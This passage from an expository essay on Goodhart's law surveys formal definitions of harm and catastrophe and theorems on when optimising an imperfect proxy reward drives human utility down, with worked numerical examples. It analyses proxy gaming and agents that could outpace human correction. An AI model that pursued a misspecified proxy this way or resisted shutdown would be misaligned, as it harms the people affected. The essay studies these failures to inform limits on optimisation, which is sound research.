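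Our three-outcome agent fits this definition, since its proxy has a default correlation of 0.78 and it ends up below 0.49. But the true reward of a base policy isn't always the baseline value. For a chatbot, the usual base policy is the model before RLHF, and the baseline value is how people would fare with no chatbot. If the original model gives worse medical advice than the leaflets people would otherwise read, RLHF can improve the model and still leave them worse off than the leaflets would. A model can also do worse than a very good base policy and still leave people better off than they would be without it.

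Philosophers disagree about whether an agent between the turning point and the baseline does any harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it. By this definition, turning the agent up from k = 1.77 to k = 2.5 does harm, because people would have been better off at the lower setting. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also requires the person's utility to fall below a default value. If that value is 0.49, turning the agent up counts only as a failure to benefit people. I think the stricter definition is better for deciding whether to deploy an agent at all, and the counterfactual comparison is better for deciding how strong to make it.

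### Harm that the average hides

An agent can stay above the baseline and still harm many people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both raise the survival rate from 50 to 80 per cent. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills, or 10 per cent of all those treated, would have survived without it.

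If the outcomes are survival and death, the two treatments have the same achieved distribution. Both have a divergence of 0.28 bits, all of it in the positive aligned component, and no formula that uses only p, q and u can distinguish them. To do that, we need a causal model of what would have happened to each patient.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected shortfall of a person's utility compared with what a default action would have given that same person, counting only the cases where there is a shortfall. Benefit is the corresponding excess. They prove that

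change in expected utility = expected benefit − expected harm.

For treatment 1 this is 0.3 = 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.3 = 0.4 − 0.1.

In another of their examples, Alice has an investment whose return is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20. If the assistant maximises her expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20, which raises the mean return to $2,000. Alice's chance of a loss is still 16 per cent, but any loss is now 20 times as large. Compared with leaving the investment alone, the expected benefit is about $2,058 and the expected harm about $158.

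They suggest subtracting a multiple of the harm from utility, so that an agent accepts harm only for a larger benefit. Whether to do this is an ethical question. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about survival would be indifferent between the two treatments, but doctors, according to the paper, systematically prefer the first. The decomposition can also be used, less controversially, to report benefit and harm separately, since an aligned component near zero could come from an agent that did nothing or from one that did a lot of both.

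### A scale for catastrophe

A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than the baseline, but the loss is not a catastrophe. To say how bad a loss is, we need a second reference point. Theorists often use the best and worst outcomes that an agent could achieve. One common measure, normalised regret, divides the shortfall from the best outcome by the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

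In the three-outcome example, the best case is 1 and the worst is −10. Doing nothing has a normalised regret of 4.6 per cent, the agent at its peak 2.3 per cent, and the agent at k = 5 about 23 per cent. These figures don't show where the agent stops being useful, because they compare each result with the best case rather than with doing nothing.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, reject the best case for this reason. They reject the worst case because it describes a capable agent that is out to hurt people, whereas the usual worry about AI is that an agent causes a disaster as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture.

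In this setting, the world moves from state to state, and each state s has a reward r*(s) that represents the designer's preferences. The utility of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. A prior probability distribution covers the designer's uncertainty about how the world works, what state it is in, and the reward function r*. The definition has three parts.

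- The baseline value V∅ is the expected utility of the trajectory that the world follows if nobody deploys an agent.
- The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected utility of a trajectory that is statistically independent of r* and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can calculate.
- For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

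When V∅ is greater than V⊥, we can rearrange the last condition to get a degree of catastrophe,

(V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥),

which is 0 for an agent that makes no difference and 1 for an agent that brings people down to the orthogonal value. The vase has a degree barely above 0. The definition supplies a scale and leaves the cut-off to the user.

The orthogonal value is low because the actual world is far from independent of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons for this: people have already improved the world to suit themselves, they will continue to do so, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the world they live in. For example, we evolved to need oxygen, which the air contains. An agent that reduces our utility to the orthogonal value eliminates the benefits of this match between the world and our preferences.

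### A grid and a city

Their mathematical example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. One random square is the best place to be and another is the worst. The reward is

r*(s) = exp(−d₊²/50) − exp(−d₋²/50),

where d₊ and d₋ are the numbers of steps from s to the best and worst squares. The starting square is usually within about ten steps of the best one, which represents past human effort. Without an agent, the state moves a step closer to the best square 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stays put, which represents continuing effort. The discount factor is 0.9.

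The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly zero, because the best and worst squares are equally likely to be anywhere, so a trajectory chosen without regard to them gains as much as it loses on average. An agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total cannot fall below −10, so the orthogonal value is far above the worst case.

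Marklund and colleagues use an example from the computer game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, because a loss on an abstract grid isn't a catastrophe in any ordinary sense. A designer has spent a long time building a city and is considering adding an AI assistant. The designer has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible world is a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

The game world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A Python program for the uniform distribution over all such worlds needs only 12 symbols, apart from a fixed opening and closing. A world drawn from it is a jumble of blocks with no city. Another very short program picks a world that contains only air. Describing a park, a library or a spider-shaped building would take many more than 12 symbols. The simplest distribution therefore gives a world without the city, but also without spider-shaped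 buildings, which is about as bad an outcome as we would expect from a powerful, indifferent agent.

### How far the definition depends on description length

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could construct a language in which the ideal city has a one-symbol name, and dismiss such languages as pathological. They also prove a theorem that holds in every language meeting a weak assumption. If C(x) is the length of the shortest program for a state x, and C(d) that for a distribution d, then

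d(x) ≤ N^−( C(x) − C(d) − 2·log C(d) − c ),

where N is the number of symbols in the language, the logarithm has base N, and c is a constant that depends on the language. Each extra symbol that a state needs divides the largest probability that a simple distribution can give it by N. For a city that takes thousands of symbols to describe, a reasonable c makes no difference.

In a small world, the result depends entirely on the constant, and the outcomes themselves give no reason to prefer one result over another. Suppose we apply the definition to our three outcomes, with the human utilities known. If the simplest distribution is uniform, the orthogonal value is (0 + 1 − 10)/3 = −3, and the agent is 0.5-catastrophic at 2.1 bits and 1-catastrophic at 3.3 bits. If the simplest distribution always picks outcome 1, the orthogonal value is 0, and the agent at k = 5 has a degree of 4.1, far above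 the top of the scale. If it always picks outcome 2, the orthogonal value is 1, which is above the baseline, and the definition has no meaning.

The example also shows how the two conditions on the orthogonal trajectory, independence from r* and simplicity, work together. If there is no doubt about r*, every trajectory is trivially independent of it, even one that leads straight to the ideal city, so only the simplicity condition restricts the choice. On the grid, the prior is so symmetrical that every independent trajectory has an expected utility of zero, and requiring simplicity makes no difference to the result. Real cases lie in between. I find the definition convincing for large worlds where good states are rare and hard to describe, but I would not use it to calculate a value for a toy model or a narrow task.

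Marklund and colleagues avoided description length in their earlier paper. Its lower reference point was the value a very capable agent would achieve by optimising a reward function unrelated to human preferences, and its upper one was the best an ignorant policy could do. In their example, a humanoid robot with a random policy falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one with a random reward function rearranges the world into something we wouldn't recognise. They gave this definition up because it works only if optimising an unrelated goal is disastrous, which is an empirical claim that a definition shouldn't assume. The newer definition lets us ask whether that claim is true.

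They also considered using an agent that acts at random as a reference point. In Minecraft such an agent would hardly change anything, so its value is close to the baseline, but when driving a car it could be close to the orthogonal value. Its value varies too much between environments to be useful for setting a scale.

### How far it depends on the prior

Expected utility in this definition is an average over the designer's uncertainty, both about the world and about their own preferences. Marklund and colleagues call the second kind specification uncertainty. The designer could write down their preferences given enough time, but hasn't yet done so. The average doesn't use the agent's beliefs, because these are part of the system under evaluation.

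Averaging over possible preferences brings back the problem of units. Suppose that r* is equally likely to be either of two reward functions, and that the agent causes 20 per cent of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value under the first and 80 per cent under the second. If the full drop is 1 unit in both cases, the degree of catastrophe is 0.5. If we multiply the second reward function by 9, which doesn't change the preferences it represents, the degree becomes 7.4/10 = 0.74. The degree passes the invariance test for a single known utility function, because it is a ratio of differences, but a prior over several requires a choice of how to convert the units of one into those of another. The grid example makes this choice implicitly by using the same formula, in the same units, for every candidate reward function.

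The average also describes the design process rather than any particular agent it produces. A process with a 1 per cent chance of lowering human utility all the way to the orthogonal value is 0.01-catastrophic, and so is one that is certain to cause 1 per cent of that drop. Expected utility requires scoring the two equally, but anyone worried about catastrophe will probably also want to know the probability of a large loss.

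A poor baseline causes a different problem. Marklund and colleagues note that in contrived cases V∅ is below V⊥, which makes the definition meaningless. In a less contrived case, the world is heading for ruin even without AI. The baseline value might then be only slightly above the orthogonal value, so a trivial further loss would count as a severe catastrophe. If the baseline on the grid were 0.1 instead of 7.8, a loss of 0.05 would be 0.5-catastrophic. It therefore helps to state the size of the whole drop from V∅ to V⊥ along with the degree.

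Cross and colleagues avoid reference points by using "catastrophic" only when unlimited pressure drives human value to its minimum (their η is a level of utility, not a share of a drop). Our three-outcome proxy is catastrophic in this sense if we start from these default probabilities, since expected utility tends to −10. The definition needs no prior or programming language. But what counts as catastrophic then depends on the worst outcome on the list, so the loss of a vase would qualify if the list contained nothing worse.

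### Two senses of "orthogonal"

The orthogonal component of an agent's divergence is the part that leaves expected human utility unchanged. The orthogonal value is the expected human utility of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The names are similar, but an agent that brings expected human utility to the orthogonal value may have no orthogonal component.

Suppose again that people want outcome 1 or 2 out of four. This time they have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so the default probabilities are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and expected human utility is 0.9. An agent that is indifferent to people scrambles everything and makes the four outcomes equally likely. Expected utility falls to 0.5. The divergence is

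D(q‖p) = 1/2 · log₂ (0.25/0.45) + 1/2 · log₂ (0.25/0.05) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

We find the aligned component by tilting the default by u until expected utility is 0.5. This gives the same uniform distribution that the agent achieved, so all 0.74 bits are in the negative aligned component and the orthogonal component is zero. If we take the uniform distribution as the simplest, the orthogonal value is 0.5 and the agent is 1-catastrophic.

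By contrast, an agent that changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0, 0.05 and 0.05 uses 0.9 bits, all orthogonal. Expected utility stays at 0.9, so the agent's degree of catastrophe is zero.

The scrambling agent needs no information about people. Its proxy could score outcomes higher the rarer they are by default. People have made the outcomes they like common, so this proxy has a correlation of −1 with human utility. If the four outcomes had already been equally likely, the same agent would have had nothing to change and would have done no harm.

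A proxy that is uncorrelated with u under the default has almost no effect on expected utility while the pressure is weak, so indifference alone isn't enough to cause harm. The danger comes from goals that are easier to achieve by undoing what people have built. In a world that people have already optimised, an agent has many ways to make things worse and few to make them better. In this example, raising expected utility from 0.9 to 1 would take only 0.15 bits, because little improvement is left, while lowering it to zero would take 3.32 bits.

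### Accident and intent

Some alignment theorists distinguish de-optimisation (collateral damage) from disoptimisation (deliberately making things worse). Garrabrant's measure, as extended to losses, treats them as collateral damage and counts the bits needed to repair them.

For deliberate damage, it is natural to ask how much disturbance was necessary to do it:

disoptimisation = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≤ E_q[u].

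For the scrambling agent, de-optimisation is 0.74 bits and disoptimisation is 0.53 bits. If an agent makes outcomes 1 and 2 impossible, de-optimisation rises to 3.32 bits and disoptimisation becomes infinite. The aligned component measures the same thing as disoptimisation but puts the achieved distribution first, so it stays finite at −3.32 bits.

Both measures are functions of p, q and u, so we can calculate them for any loss, but we can't use them to tell whether the agent intended it. An accident can be as harmful as malice at the same divergence. The scrambling agent produced the uniform distribution, and so would an agent that used 0.74 bits to lower human utility as far as possible. The three-outcome agent at k = 10 did nearly as much harm as possible for its divergence. Its proxy started with a correlation of 0.78 with human utility, but the agent used 9.61 bits to do damage that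 a deliberate enemy would have needed 9.57 bits to do.

An enemy would lower expected human utility towards zero in either world, but the effect of an agent that favours rare outcomes depends on the default probabilities. In the world that people have arranged to suit themselves, more bits would take this agent past the uniform distribution and drive expected utility towards zero, as an enemy would. If the world suited people badly to begin with, with default probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45, an agent that used 0.74 bits to make rare outcomes more common would raise expected utility from 0.1 to 0.5, and its aligned component would be +0.74 bits.

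## When pursuing an imperfect proxy must end badly

The agents so far have optimised their proxies with limited strength. Several theorems describe what happens as that strength, k, grows without limit. If every outcome was possible by default, nearly all the probability ends up on the outcomes that score highest on the proxy, and the default largely stops mattering. Whether people end up better or worse off then depends on how good those few outcomes are for them.

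### Proxies that leave something out

In the model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the proxy omits at least one of the attributes that people value. Human utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. Having more of any attribute uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

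In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Human utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has both attributes at 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone.

Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a utility of 6. The agent can first raise happiness to 3.58 by using the spare resources. After that, it can increase happiness only by giving up beauty.

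| Beauty | Highest possible happiness | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Sacrificing the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the agent still does it because beauty isn't part of its proxy.

The earlier result that omitted attributes end at their minimum is the first of the paper's two main theorems. To prove it, suppose that some omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

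People might not mind losing the omitted attribute, so this doesn't yet prove harm. The second theorem gives a condition under which they must end up worse off. For any level of human utility, the set of affordable states that are at least that good must be compact, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. Compact here means that the set is closed and doesn't extend infinitely far in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore makes it either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.

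When this condition holds, an agent pursuing any incomplete proxy will push human utility down to any given level or lower, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If that level is below the starting utility, the agent will leave people worse off.

The proof uses the same trade as before, lowering an omitted attribute and raising an included one. Among the feasible states with utility at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score because the set is compact. The agent can still make the trade from that state, which gives a higher proxy score than any state that meets the level. Maximising the proxy must therefore take utility below the level.

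If beauty in the example could fall to −5, happiness would reach 4.32, only 0.07 higher than before, and utility would be −0.68. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would still be 4.32 to two decimal places, and utility would be −5.68.

Compactness fails if a trade keeps benefiting people however far the agent takes it. In another of Neth's examples, human utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y alone. The agent gains a unit of y for each unit of x it gives up, and people value y twice as much as x, so they benefit from every trade. In the same world, an agent that maximised x alone would harm people without limit. Compactness is therefore the condition for all incomplete proxies to fail, though some can fail without it.

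Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain when the agent devotes a little more of the resource to it. They also show that compactness holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and the amount of resource needed to increase an attribute further never gets close to zero. Diminishing returns of this kind are common.

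They apply the model to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Human utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has every attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. An agent that maximises the sum of any two attributes ends with those two at 7.07 and the others at zero, for a utility of 14.1. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and human utility eventually falls below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

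### When the omission leaves people worse off

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for two reasons. First, it can hold when the agent does no harm. In the happiness example, suppose the world starts with both attributes at 2, for a utility of 4. The agent still ends in the corner with no beauty, but utility there is 4.25, so people gain. The lower bound on beauty prevents a loss. The theorem shows only that people would lose if beauty could fall far enough.

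Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If we choose a level at or below that limit, every feasible state reaches it, and the feasible states extend infinitely far. But a lower limit doesn't prevent harm. We could squeeze the utilities in the happiness example into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps all the states in the same order. The agent would end in the same corner, and people starting at 3 and 3 would still be worse off.

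Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start.

The first theorem implies that the agent's final state has every omitted attribute at its minimum. That state therefore can't be the best one under Minimal Balance, and it must be worse than the starting state under Actual Balance. Both conditions hold if the world starts with happiness and beauty at 3, but only Minimal Balance holds if they both start at 2.

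The corresponding losses can be very different. Compared with the best state, optimising happiness alone loses 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 units of utility wherever the world starts. Compared with the start, it loses 1.75 units in the first case and gains 0.25 in the second. Finding and maximising the true utility function would be better than optimising the proxy if doing so used up less than 2.40 units.

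Actual Balance is the condition that no amount of the measured attributes can make up for the complete loss of the omitted one. It depends only on how people rank states, so it applies even if the sizes of utilities mean nothing. But the argument relies mostly on this condition, which is easy to believe if the proxy omits something like human survival and much less so if it omits the colour of a product's packaging. Whether a particular proxy satisfies the condition is an empirical question.

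The theorem also compares the final state with the starting state, whose value may differ from the baseline value because the world could have improved or got worse without the agent. It gives no rate of convergence, so an agent could stop long before reaching the harmful states. Neth accepts that optimising a proxy often helps in the short run.

### Changing the proxy along the way

The theorems assume that the proxy is fixed and that the agent can change every attribute the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions can prevent the harm. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, and the other attributes count the same in the proxy as in human utility, any increase in the proxy raises human utility by the same amount.

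Another option is for people to keep changing the proxy. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one before anyone could react. The only safe choice would be to switch the agent off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, improving it slightly also makes people better off.

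In the happiness example, whichever of happiness and beauty is scarcer has the higher sensitivity. People could approach the best state by repeatedly switching the agent to the scarcer one. With more attributes, they could reach the best state by letting the agent trade only between the most and least sensitive ones, holding the others constant and choosing the pair again after each step.

Neth points out that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when things start to get worse. But people may not notice a decline in something they can't measure, and the damage may appear only after a delay. They also have to tell whether the agent caused the damage, and the agent has to let them switch it off.

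### Proxies that include everything

Neth also objects that a proxy can include every attribute and still be imperfect because it combines them too simply. For example, it might give them equal weights because nobody knows the right ones. Cross and colleagues study proxies of this kind, as well as proxies that match human utility in almost every state.

Their definition of an optimiser covers more than exponential tilting. For a proxy with bounded scores, it has three conditions:

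1. At k = 0, the achieved distribution is the default.
2. The expected proxy score never falls as k increases.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of a score arbitrarily close to the maximum approaches 1.

An agent that jumps to a single top-scoring state as soon as k is above zero also counts as an optimiser. A proxy is η-catastrophic if expected human utility ends at or below η for every optimiser and every default that gives all states some probability. This definition is strict. If two states tie for the highest proxy score and one of them is good, the proxy isn't η-catastrophic, because some optimiser would jump to the good one.

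The designers test a proxy and use it if it passes. Cross and colleagues ask when an η-catastrophic proxy could pass. In one version, the test guarantees that the proxy rises with exactly the attributes that people value, but not that it trades them off as people do.

The Pareto frontier is the set of states where increasing any attribute requires reducing another. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when human utility is η or less at some point on this frontier.

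One direction of the proof is simple. Any state off the frontier has an alternative with more of some attribute and no less of the others, and that alternative must have a higher proxy score. So the state with the highest proxy score is on the frontier, and the proxy is η-catastrophic only if that state has a human utility of η or less. For the other direction, with two attributes, we can draw a downward-sloping curve through any point on the frontier that touches no other possible state. We then choose a proxy that has this curve as a contour line, with higher scores beyond it. The point on the frontier is the only possible state with the top score, so every optimiser goes there.

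In the happiness example, the frontier runs from all happiness to all beauty, and utility is lowest at the two ends, where it is 4.25. A proxy that includes both attributes can therefore lead to a utility as low as the proxy that omitted beauty did, but no lower, and only if its weights are badly wrong. If the proxy is x + w·y, where the correct value of w is 1, the agent ends where 2^y = 20w/(1 + w), as long as that gives a positive y.

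| Weight on beauty, w | Final happiness | Final beauty | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty costs people less than 3 per cent of the best possible utility, even with unlimited optimisation.

The shape of the frontier also matters. If one state is best in every respect, the attributes don't compete and no proxy of this kind can go wrong. A proxy can drive human utility to its minimum only if some state is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other. The all-happiness corner isn't such a state, because having slightly less happiness and still no beauty would be worse. Cross and colleagues regard shapes that allow complete catastrophe and shapes that rule out even partial catastrophe as equally unnatural.

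### One wrong value in four

The second kind of test compares the proxy with human utility state by state. There are finitely many states, and both functions take values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes if it differs from human utility in at most a fraction β of the states.

If people consider no state perfect, so that every utility is below 1, a single error can be catastrophic. If the proxy wrongly gives the worst state a score of 1, that state has the highest score, and every optimiser eventually makes it almost certain. The test rules this out only if β is less than one divided by the number of states, which allows no errors.

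Perfect states provide some protection because a catastrophic proxy has to score every one of them too low. Otherwise, some optimiser could choose a perfect state. If people's utilities take at least three different values and m states are perfect, the proxy needs at least m + 1 errors. With 10 perfect states among 1,000, that means at least 11 errors, or 1.1 per cent of states. This protection depends on proxy scores being capped at 1. If they could go higher, one error would again be enough.

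The earlier railway example has no perfect setting, so one error is enough. The three safe settings have human utilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the proxy is wrong only about the crash, which it scores 1 instead of 0. We saw that if crashes are rare by default, weak optimisation helps at first. Suppose instead that the four settings start out equally likely, so that expected human utility is 0.50. If the agent tilts this default by its proxy, the probability of a crash at strength k is

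exp(k) / (exp(0.9k) + exp(0.7k) + exp(0.4k) + exp(k)).

At k = 5, the four terms in the denominator are about 90, 33, 7 and 148. The crash has a probability of 148/279, or 53 per cent, and expected human utility is

(0.9 × 90 + 0.7 × 33 + 0.4 × 7) / 279 ≈ 0.38.

| k | D(q‖p) | Crash probability | Expected human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 bits | 37% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.49 bits | 53% | 0.38 |
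| 10 | 0.95 bits | 70% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1.45 bits | 88% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.94 bits | 99% | 0.01 |

The proxy score of the crash is only slightly higher than that of the best setting, so the agent strongly favours the crash only when k is large. At k = 5, the aligned component is −0.08 bits and the orthogonal component is 0.40 bits. As k grows without limit, the total approaches 2 bits, all of it in the negative aligned component, and the agent's behaviour approaches that of an agent minimising human utility.

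More switches make the test harder. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and one wrong value among them could be enough.

### A thin spike

Requiring the proxy to vary smoothly from state to state does not rule out this problem. In the third version, Cross and colleagues represent states as points in a box, which could stand for the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Human utility and the proxy are continuous, and both run from 0 to 1. A proxy passes if the probability that it differs from human utility by more than a tolerance α, at a randomly sampled state, is below β. They prove that for any human utility function of this kind and any positive α and β, however small, a catastrophic proxy can pass.

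The construction has three steps:

1. Copy human utility, but raise the lowest values slightly and lower the highest ones slightly, by less than α. No state now scores 1.
2. Choose a state where human utility is 0, and add a thin spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a thin downward spike somewhere else, so that the proxy still uses the whole scale.

The proxy and human utility differ by more than α only inside the spikes. We can make the spikes thin enough that the chance of sampling a state inside them is below β. The tip of the upward spike is the only state that scores 1, so every optimiser ends up concentrating probability around it. Human utility is continuous, so states close to the tip are nearly as bad as the tip.

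Suppose states are numbers x between 0 and 1, all equally likely by default and in the test, and human utility is x. We require the proxy to be within 0.1 of human utility in more than 99.9 per cent of states. Our proxy stays between 0.05 and 0.95 except for an upward spike at x = 0 and a downward one at x = 0.5, each extending 0.0003 from its centre. The spikes cover less than 0.1 per cent of the states, so the proxy passes. A designer who checked a thousand random states would miss the upward spike about three times in four.

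| k | D(q‖p) | Probability of the upward spike | Expected human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.8 bits | 0.03% | 0.89 |
| 75 | 3.7 bits | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 150 | 4.5 bits | 6% | 0.91 |
| 200 | 8.4 bits | 39% | 0.60 |
| 300 | 18.1 bits | 98% | 0.01 |

Expected human utility rises for a long time, nearly doubling before the spike has any noticeable effect, and then collapses.

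Testing only the worst state wouldn't help much. The proxy would have to be roughly correct there, which rules out complete catastrophe, but its spike could be right next to that state, where human utility is almost as low. Cross and colleagues note that η-catastrophic proxies therefore still exist for every η above zero.

### Would training produce such a proxy?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute, under strong assumptions about the world. The results of Cross and colleagues need weaker assumptions, but they show only that at least one of the proxies that pass the test is catastrophic. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy isn't natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

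We can't say how likely a catastrophe is without a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning favours them too. But simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, as it did for the orthogonal value, so the probability of any particular proxy could be almost anything unless we know more about training.

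The railway example shows that a bad outcome can be possible but unlikely. Suppose we pick one of the four settings at random and replace its correct value in the proxy with a random number between 0 and 1. With unlimited optimisation, the agent causes a crash in only 2.5 per cent of cases and chooses the best setting in 75 per cent. Average human utility rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Even a proxy with three wrong values out of four does no harm if it still gives the best setting the highest score.

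The agent is more likely to choose a state with a random proxy score when there are more states. Suppose there are a thousand states, the best has a human utility of 0.9, and each state independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting a random proxy score. The probability that at least one of these random scores is above 0.9 is 63 per cent. With a million states, it is almost certain. The agent then ends up in a state whose score is unrelated to human utility. This will usually be an ordinary state, not the worst one, so human utility averages about what we would get by picking a state at random.

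In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar argument for Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the right one among familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it does, we should expect the highest-scoring state to be no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to us.

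Carlsmith doesn't consider this an airtight argument that values must match exactly. The argument still needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. In our larger world the errors were independent, so more states meant more chances for a bad state to get the top score. The errors in the weights on happiness and beauty also remained under unlimited optimisation, but they did little harm unless they were large. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different" values, such as values that leave out boredom or consciousness.

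He is mainly concerned that the argument seems to count against other people as well. Some of his friends would accept a future that repeats the same wonderful experience for ever, which Yudkowsky thinks would be worthless. Two utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. Even a person's own values change over time. If any small difference in values were fatal, nobody could trust anyone else with great power, or even their own future self.

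Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis that people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough, and says it still needs a defence. He nonetheless expects many people to produce a far better future than an AI with an arbitrary goal would. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimisation, and finding out why could help us judge which differences in an AI's values matter. His argument doesn't show that AI systems' values will differ from ours only in harmless ways.

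*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes more cautiously from the same uncertainty that we can't locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. It argues that training never produces exactly the system that the designers' objective specifies, because models have limited capacity, data is finite and the search for the best model stops early. The objective is itself an imperfect version of what the designers want. How much harm these gaps cause under strong optimisation depends on how they behave at the extremes, which nobody can measure without a formula for the true goal.

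El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work, on which this argument builds, supports the claim about the breaking point. In three of their cases, the standard deviation of the proxy's error is 1/256 of the goal's, so the proxy and goal have a correlation of about 0.99999. If the goal is bounded and very large errors are relatively common, optimisation starts to do harm at roughly 8 bits, which means keeping the best 1 in 256 candidates. If extreme values of the goal are fairly common too, harm may not begin until about 22 bits, or 1 in 4 million. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising with more optimisation. The correlation is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict the breaking point.

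Knowing the average size of the errors isn't enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true goal, yet selecting for the proxy lowers the goal without limit. This happens because extreme errors are most common where the goal is lowest. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also accompany low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum.

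In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a designer chooses among 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm using a test that underestimates how much the recommendations will shape a user's tastes. Test scores correlate with the true goal at 0.8, but the version with the best test score achieves 986 on the true goal, while the best version achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this simple model proves anything about real recommender systems.

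*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and calls the harmful case a plausible default, because human preferences are complex and a proxy can go wrong in many ways. This step is weaker because if we can't measure the extreme errors, we can't show that they are harmful either, and errors in a trained model needn't resemble independent noise or a carefully placed spike.

The case for limiting optimisation doesn't depend on that step. In the spike example, raising k from 10 to 75 adds only 0.07 to expected human utility, while raising it to 300 removes nearly all of that utility. A designer who knew that such a spike might exist could reasonably stop at 10. Cross and colleagues also favour limits, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of actions.

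Choosing the limit is harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but it doesn't derive the size of the margin. A limit of 4 bits would have worked well for the spike, which had a default probability of 0.03 per cent. In the railway example with equally likely settings, the agent did harm from the start and needed only 2 bits to make a crash certain.

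## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

In language-model training, developers usually limit optimisation by capping or penalising D(q‖p). Whether this also limits harm depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, how rare they are by default and where the default comes from.

### Bounded utility

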